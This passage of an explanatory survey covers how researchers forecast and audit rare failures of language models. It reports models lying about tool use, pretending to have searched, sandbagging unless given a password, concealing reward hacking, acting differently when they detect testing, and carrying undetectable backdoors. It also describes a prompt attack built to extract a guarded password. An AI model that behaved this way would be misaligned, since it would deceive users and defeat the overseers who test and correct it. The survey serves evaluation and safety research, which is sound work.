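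Jones and colleagues trace the errors to three causes, including chance in the highest test scores and a tail that isn't straight. The method treats the top score among 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. This tends to make the forecast rise too fast, which may explain why they saw more overestimates than underestimates. A tail that isn't straight can push the forecast either way.

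The most serious problem is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of prompts contain text that a computer has optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually includes at least one. If the test set has none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and no statistical refinement can account for the rare ones unless the ordinary prompts carry some information about them.

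Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model so that a line fitted to a small test set predicts the worst cases in a larger one. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password example. A version meant to alter the model as little as possible cut the error 3.2-fold on the WildChat prompts. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

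Forecasts can also extrapolate to more attempts at each request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* fitted a Beta model to 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, then forecast the share that would produce at least one harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.7 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. A simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate directly was off by 12 points, partly because it assumes that a request with no harmful answers in 100 attempts will never produce one. However, the forecast covers only ten times as many attempts as the test, and a fit to one set of requests, attack and judge doesn't carry over to another.

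### Replaying real conversations

Extrapolation needs a test set that resembles deployment. A developer with an earlier model already in use has such a set in its logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI uses these logs:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. The part they keep is called the prefix.
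2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader, which is another language model, count each known kind. The share of answers that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

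If the prefixes are a fair sample of future use, the failure rate in the simulation estimates the failure rate after release, with no need for a tail formula. The method regenerates only one answer per conversation, and early trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished work. They finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release because they had improved the simulation in the meantime, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

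The data come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API use, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore cover consumer chat and provide little evidence about companies that build the model into their own products.

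### Successes and failures

Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. For the disallowed-content behaviours that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 such cases, while the existing tests, which use prompts that had previously made models misbehave, were right in 7.

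The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

In the main test, the simulation was also no better on average than that simple assumption (*p* = 0.66), although it had the lower error for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These included 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It would therefore make sense to use the simulation only for behaviours whose rates are about to change, but a developer can't know in advance which those are.

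The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would become about three times as common, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate alone. But it did worse on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation's forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

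To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations. The model and the type of conversation were then the same, so any remaining gap between simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulated environment. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves real users, and they have since corrected it.

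A forecast can match the failure rate observed after release even when both are wrong. Both depend on the same grader, so if it misses half of all fabricated facts before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate.

The researchers also report mistakes in their registered analysis, which they corrected after seeing the outcomes. One was a wrongly copied baseline rate that had favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the simulation still beat rate estimates derived from OpenAI's existing tests (*p* = 0.047), but they say this result should no longer count as confirmatory. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests in the company's safety reviews, and this evidence supports giving it about that much weight.

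### How rare a failure can the audit find?

Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's answers, or 1 in 35,000. They tested this by auditing the 700,000 real conversations after release. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there are up to ten new behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

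The audit found nothing new. This result supports the prediction only if the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which the researchers assumed but did not demonstrate. Their best evidence is that the same kind of audit, run on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, would have caught calculator hacking before that model's release. They call this evidence limited because it concerns only one, fairly common behaviour.

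The threshold is also high relative to the amount of use. At ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic, a failure in 1 of every 35,000 answers would happen about 75,000 times a day if it were equally common in all conversations. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one example. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling for failures this rare. OpenAI describes a tool, LASER, that selects conversations worth evaluating, but testers could calculate a failure rate from its selections only if they knew how likely each conversation was to be selected.

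### Does the model notice the simulation?

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks, and asked it which were tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested or overseen. On all three measures, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This makes it less likely that the model behaved well in the simulation because it detected testing or oversight, though the search can't reveal anything the model left out of its written reasoning.

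### A version for outsiders

Simulation requires conversations but no access to a model's weights. OpenAI explains that privacy usually prevents laboratories from sharing their conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute. It contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to publish. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of them.

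The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

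An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common, but could not measure rare ones. Finding no failures in 100,000 answers only rules out rates above about 3 in 100,000, and GPT-5.4 showed some of the tracked behaviours about that often. It is also unclear whether the method works as well for other companies' models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers could check their forecasts only against OpenAI's private data, so an outsider studying another provider would have no comparable way to check theirs.

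### When the forecasts must fail

Both strategies fail if the sample contains no trace of the problem. A line fitted to 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss an unfamiliar type of prompt that makes up one in 100,000, unless ordinary prompts give some hint of it. Simulation uses far more conversations, so it would probably catch that type. But if the new model can do something its predecessor could not, the old conversations may contain no requests for it, however many the developer replays.

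Forecasts can also fail because users adapt. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't learn from the model's answers, but a real attacker who gets a promising reply will try variations on the prompt, and one who succeeds may publish it. A prompt that was one in a billion when the developer made the forecast could then turn up thousands of times a day. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two prompt distributions are almost identical by standard measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling forecasts also require new prompts to resemble the tested ones. Simulation includes adaptation to the old model, such as jailbreaks people were already using, but it can't include what they will learn from the new one.

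Long agentic tasks are the hardest to forecast. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and the probability of one sentence or key word is a poor predictor of whether it will eventually delete the wrong files. Replaying the task is also difficult because the tools' responses depend on files and services that may have changed since. Williams and colleagues experimented with about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex, and used another language model to simulate the tools. When the simulator had no extra information, a model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

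That comparison covers only the last turn of a session, and a simulation can look realistic yet produce rare failures at the wrong rate. The original session also becomes a less useful guide once the new model acts differently from the old one. Testing an unreleased model on live systems would remove the need for simulation, but the model could leak data or damage files during the test.

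## What can queries alone prove about a model?

Queries can bound a model's average failure rate, for example at 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. They cannot show that the model never fails, because it may fail only on inputs the tester does not try.

### One bad input among many

Suppose a model behaves safely on every input except one, the trigger, which is equally likely to be any of *N* inputs. A tester sends *q* queries and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. This freedom doesn't help. Until the tester hits the trigger, the model answers exactly as a safe model would, so the answers reveal only that the inputs tried so far are not the trigger. The tester might as well have written a list of *q* inputs beforehand, and that list includes the trigger with probability at most

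q / N.

If the trigger is a sequence of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, then *N* is 50,000⁸, or about 3.9 × 10³⁷. A billion queries find it with probability at most

10⁹ / (3.9 × 10³⁷) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²⁹.

If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, the tester can pack many candidates into each query. A prompt of a million tokens contains about a million eight-token sequences, but a billion such queries would still have only about a 2.6 × 10⁻²³ chance of including the trigger. A tester who initially put the probability that the model has such a trigger at 50% should still put it at almost exactly 50% after a billion clean queries.

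If the tester had drawn the same billion queries at random from ordinary use, they would have shown that the average failure rate is below about 3 in a billion. The two results are compatible because a string that nobody types by chance adds practically nothing to the average, even though a person who knows it can make the model fail every time.

The *q*/*N* bound assumes that the tester knows nothing about the trigger. A real trigger may be a date, a name or a common phrase, and a tester who can narrow the candidates to ten billion has a 10% chance of finding it with a billion queries. The bound also assumes that prompts close to the trigger have no effect on the answer. If they change it slightly, the tester can follow those changes towards the trigger, much as subset simulation follows the length of answers.

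### Impossibility results and their assumptions

A hidden failure does more damage if its trigger is rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong a tester can be in that case. Let *ε* be the share of test prompts that trigger the failure, *δ* the share of real prompts that do, and *L* the extra harm from a triggered answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws *m* test prompts at random and tries to estimate the average harm after release. Compare the unsafe model with a safe one that gives the same answers to all other prompts. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error on at least one of the two models is at least

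(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose one test prompt in a million triggers the failure, 1% of real prompts do, and *L* is 1. The unsafe model then causes 0.01 more harm per prompt than the safe one. After 100,000 tests, the tester's average error on one of the models is still at least 0.0023. After five million tests, this lower bound drops below 0.00002, because the tester has very probably seen the trigger by then.

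The result assumes the tester has no sample of real use. A developer who replays users' past conversations with an earlier model has such a sample, at least for the kinds of request users already make.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose their prompts adaptively. If the triggers are scattered at random, every query hits one with probability *ε*, however cleverly the tester chooses it. The guaranteed error is then only (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), which is less than one in four million when *ε* is one in a million. The error is small because randomly scattered triggers are as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption to get triggers that are common in use but that a tester can't find. Somebody in the deployment environment must hold a secret for making triggers, and the tester must be unable to run the model's internal check separately. Srivastava acknowledges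 that the result fails if the tester can run that check.

A model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each without a secret. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is probably being tested, which may change what it does. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model is evaluation-aware, a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish a well-intentioned model from one that behaves well only during tests. The tests still provide evidence about how the model behaves under the conditions they cover. The argument is weaker when tests are hard to recognise, as with OpenAI's replayed conversations.

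### Undetectable backdoors

A developer, or somebody who tampers with training, can also hide a failure on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds its key change the model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and then sell that service to applicants.

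"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can contain a backdoor that queries cannot detect. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, so the altered classifier is just as accurate in ordinary tests. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the tester make new ones.

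That result covers only testers who send queries. For testers who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability for two much narrower kinds of model, both shallow networks that use randomly chosen features. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks. The person with the key can find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. Even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester distinguish an altered network from an unaltered one. The result requires a first layer that is random, compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a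 limited range.

| Result | Models covered | What the tester may see | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, general result | Any classifier | Answers to queries | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box results | Two kinds of shallow network with random features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
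| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | All weights | None for hiding the backdoor, though its exclusive value to the key-holder requires one |

An undetectable backdoor may give its owner little power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 white-box results, people without the key can produce adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. They also describe a 2024 extension to some language models that relies on cryptographic tools far too inefficient for practical use. Ordinary language models learn their first layer during training, so they don't meet the conditions of the 2026 theorem. The general result against query-only testers is therefore much more relevant to today's large models than the white-box results are.

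Backdoors planted through poisoning are easier to analyse with white-box access. In poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that pair triggering inputs with the desired bad answer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule for recognising a trigger if the rule enters training only through the labels on these examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. By the same argument, an attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no set-up produced a backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

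But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem helps a company that has already caught several attacks, but an auditor who has never seen the trigger is still limited by the *q*/*N* bound.

### Why auditors ask for more than queries

The strongest results above concern deliberately hidden triggers, but Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is also inadequate for auditing ordinary failures. They compare such an audit to evaluating software without being able to read or change its source code, and give four reasons.

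Their most general objection is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they tend to miss failures outside the usual test sets. An auditor with the weights still can't try every input, but can direct the search better, because gradients show which changes to an input would make a failure more likely.

Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. A service may place filters before and after the model, and the auditor sees only their combined effect, as in the RareTrap tests of Claude. The service could have a low failure rate because a good filter hides an unsafe model, which matters if someone bypasses the filter.

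They warn that the results can also mislead, because they depend on the auditor's choice of prompts. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the prompts can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can partly prevent this by keeping their prompts secret and replacing them often.

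Their remaining objection is that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable, whereas access to the model's internals lets an auditor check whether an explanation matches the computation. This matters to someone who has lost a job or a loan because of an automated decision and may be entitled to know why. It matters less for measuring a failure rate, which requires only counting failures.

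Access to a model's activations also has limits when failures are rare. Srivastava analyses a tester who has a probe, a program that reads the model's activations and reports whether a trigger has fired. The probe makes mistakes, so the tester corrects its results with Rogan and Gladen's formula for imperfect diagnostic tests. Suppose the probe catches 90% of triggers and wrongly reports one on 10% of other prompts. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in the average harm, with 95% confidence, Srivastava's theorem requires about 1.5 million prompts from real use and as many from the test distribution. An error of at most one in a million requires about 150 trillion of each. The theorem also assumes that the tester has a working probe and knows its error rates.

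### The case for black-box access as the minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. A harmful answer to a query is direct evidence about the system people use, provided the auditor queried that same system. Training data and source code are less conclusive because the auditor still has to infer how the system would behave. For instance, a dataset may contain biased text without making the finished model biased.

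They also see practical advantages. The developer doesn't have to reveal proprietary code or data. The same test works on models with quite different designs, and it still works after the developer changes the training method. Because it is fairly cheap, auditors can repeat it often. They can also run it before release and on situations that have not yet arisen, which an audit of past records cannot cover.

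Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always enough. It can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not provide the evidence a court needs. In such cases they recommend additional information, such as token probabilities, but they think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues would give auditors considerably more, though neither group proposes to do without queries.

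To decide how much evidence an audit needs, Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, corresponds to a legal presumption. For rare failures, the choice of presumption largely decides the result. Suppose the presumption is that a model fails at most once in a million uses. A model that actually fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tests without a failure, which would leave the presumption in place. If the presumption is instead that the model fails more than once in a million uses, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure to overturn it.

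### Blind audits of sandbagging models

Researchers have tested what deeper access adds by planting hidden behaviour in models and asking auditors to find it. In an early test in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its training reward and to conceal that it did so. Four teams audited the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three identified the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

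Auditors did much worse in a later exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, in which a model hides its real abilities during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of similar size, had to decide which models were sandbagging.

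In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for signs of deception in a model's activations, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen correct examples for each test, and it classified two of the five correctly.

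Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so these scores don't show that the methods are worse than guessing, or that they work. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and so few models can't support estimates of how often auditors succeed.

Transcripts and prompts did not expose the sandbagging models because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers. Those answers contained ordinary mistakes, so the auditors saw nothing suspicious. Finding the password would have exposed the deception, but the auditors would have had to search for it without knowing what it was. The probes detected deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms on honest models because of the odd habits.

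Training on a single correct example brought out the sandbagging models' full ability on that test without the password. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training access is therefore more useful for measuring a model's ability than for detecting sandbagging. Models that sandbag for reasons of their own might resist such training better than models with a password.

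### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. Their benchmark, AuditBench, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

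The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always set the model's system prompt and talk to it, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
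| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Each of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

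The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. With each, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results to the investigator. Without that help, the investigator often made poor use of the tool. For example, in two-thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model continue raw text, it never did.

Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. On one model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, 14 with one that describes activations in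 words, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

Another behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. No internal tool helped to find it. But when the investigator had the models write the user's side of a conversation, the models invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

These results are good evidence that deeper access doesn't automatically improve an audit, but weaker evidence that an ordinary outsider can do without it. An ordinary chat window doesn't let a user continue raw text or write the start of the model's answer, so the figure closest to what the public could achieve is 35.5%. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

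AuditBench's results also have little bearing on failures that occur once in a million uses. Some of the behaviours it tests appear in ordinary answers, and the researchers trained each model to hide only one or a few things. This narrow extra training may leave unusually clear traces. A more capable investigator might make better use of the internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. For example, one model wrote programs to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. Its internal features pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

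*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a detector that starts without any guess about the trigger or the behaviour. It uses further training and the model's activations to bring out hidden conditional behaviour. Its evaluation used 518 groups of synthetic inputs. Most were broad and realistic, but a handful were deliberately close to a trigger, which may have made those cases easier than a real search. In a test with reward hacking, it was hard to tell whether the detector had found the hidden tendency or only signs of where the model had received extra training.

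### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification could in principle rule out the hidden failures that all these methods may miss. A program tries to prove that a network has a property on every input in a given set, instead of testing a sample of inputs.

The difficulty arises even in simple networks. Many are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function, which a program can check exactly. But *k* units allow up to 2^*k* patterns of on and off, so 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical programs save work by covering many patterns at once with approximate limits. These limits usually get looser from layer to layer, so the program may fail to prove something that is true.

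Exact proofs are practical mainly for small networks. Approximate methods can handle larger image classifiers, usually to show that small changes to a particular picture don't change its label. That is a much weaker result than a proof that a model with billions of weights gives no harmful answer to any prompt, and no such proof appears to exist for a large language model.

Apart from the problem of size, proving that a model gives no harmful answers requires first defining "harmful" precisely enough for a program to apply. In practice, another language model usually does the judging. Because the model being tested samples its answers at random, a harmful answer is never impossible, so a proof could only show that its probability is below some limit.

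Undetectable backdoors also make verification harder. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can have a backdoor that lets a tiny change to any input alter its output, yet no efficient program can distinguish it from a robust classifier. A reliable and efficient verifier would therefore have to reject the robust classifier too. Developers may avoid this problem by building networks that are easier to verify, for instance by limiting how much each layer can magnify a change.

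Another option is for the developer to prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm correctly, with random numbers that it did not choose alone. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also works best when the customer already knows which algorithm to use, because the proof doesn't show that an algorithm devised by the developer is trustworthy.

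### Su's argument for statistics

If proofs are out of reach, analysts have to rely on samples. Su (2025) argues in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (revised January 2026) that this is likely to remain so. Su likens language models to the systems biologists study. These have many unknown interactions, so biologists depend much more on statistics than physicists, who can often predict how a system will behave from known laws.

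One of his reasons is the size and complexity of language models. They combine many kinds of component and have up to nearly a trillion parameters, too many for anyone to work out their behaviour from the bottom up. Su acknowledges mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's internal computations, but considers it expensive and says that it often explains only isolated parts. His other reason is that no single design is correct, since different architectures and training methods give good results. This is less persuasive, because it makes a general theory of language models harder to find but doesn't prevent anyone from analysing one particular model.

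Su's argument is a good reason to use statistics, but not to restrict the data to prompts and answers. He recommends using any intermediate measurements that are available, and Angell and colleagues' importance sampling is a statistical method that needs the weights. A model's opacity also doesn't make a sample more informative.

Researchers outside the large companies can work on many of the statistical problems that Su lists, because these problems need little computing power and often require only the ability to send queries to an existing model.

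## Is the model being tested the model people use?

Answers to queries are evidence about the system that returned them, which may not be the system the public uses. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software. A security report can name an exact version of a program, and anyone can check whether they have it. A hosted model's name doesn't reliably identify one version, because it can lead to different systems on different days or for different users.

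### What lies between the analyst and the weights

A hosted service surrounds the model with other software. Michaelov and colleagues list system prompts, filters, web search, stored information about the user and hidden reasoning among the possible components. An outsider can't tell how much of the system's behaviour comes from the language model and how much from these other components, a difficulty they call the credit assignment problem.

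A failure rate measured through an API (an interface for programs) may not hold in the same company's chat application. The application may use a different system prompt, and small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers considerably. Most chat services keep at least part of their system prompt secret.

Filters may cause developers and outsiders to measure different failure rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company tests the model's responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks without its production safeguards. An outsider usually tests the model and its safeguards together, as in the RareTrap study of Claude.

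A service may also route requests to different models. Suppose it sends 90% of requests to a model that fails once in a million uses and 10% to a cheaper one that fails once in 10,000. The overall failure rate is then about eleven times the main model's. If routing depends on region or account type, a tester may never reach the cheaper model.

Providers also compress models to save money, most often by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. They can change how much a reasoning model reasons before it answers, and the user may see only the answer.

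Any of these parts can change without the model's name changing. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI rolled the update back within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

### Comparing two sets of answers

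A user can't inspect the weights behind a service, but can test whether its answers come from the same distribution as a reference model's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to both systems, collects several answers to each prompt and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.

Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let *P* be the reference distribution, *Q* the service's distribution, and *S* the average similarity between two randomly drawn answers to the same prompt. Then

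D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 · S(P, Q).

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If *P* and *Q* are the same, answers from different systems are on average as similar as answers from one system, and *D* is zero.

For example, suppose the prompt has two possible answers, "red" and "blue". The reference model gives each half the time, while the service gives "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.5. So *D* is 0.5 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.18.

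Samples vary by chance, so the tester needs to know how large *D* could be if the systems were identical. To estimate this, the tester can pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate *D* each time. If the original *D* is larger than at least 95% of the recalculated values, the tester rejects the hypothesis of identical systems at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each system, with up to 50 tokens per answer. The test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones.

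In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by a particular company. The audit covered nine companies and four models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights that Meta had released. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

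A failure shows that the answers are different, but not why or whether they are worse. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, which a different decoding setting could explain. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

With a closed model, outsiders have no reference weights. They can compare today's answers with last month's, but a match doesn't rule out that the service has been using a substitute all along.

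### Partial substitution and drift

Later work found the test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported that the test's power against quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is no better than chance for a test at the 5% level. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software, so an honest provider could fail the test.

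A provider could make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a share *ε* of answers comes from the substitute, *D* is *ε*² times its value for full substitution. At 10% substitution, *D* is a hundredth as large, so the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. An honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt tends to shift the whole batch of answers, while using a different model for some queries adds a few odd ones. The company reports that its test detects low rates of substitution with few queries and outperforms adapted versions of earlier tests.

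*DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a reference model on the tester's own computer. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank among the reference answers. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often agents choose each available tool in a fixed set of situations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) follows token probabilities over time, which is possible only where a service returns them.

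Providers sometimes supply their own indicators of change. OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six OpenAI model names, using the same prompt, settings and account throughout. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers. The codes varied even for dated versions, which are supposed to stay fixed.

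The codes show that a dated model name doesn't identify a single configuration. The weights may not have changed, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, and a change of hardware might produce a new one. OpenAI has since deprecated the field containing the codes, and its newer interface doesn't return it.

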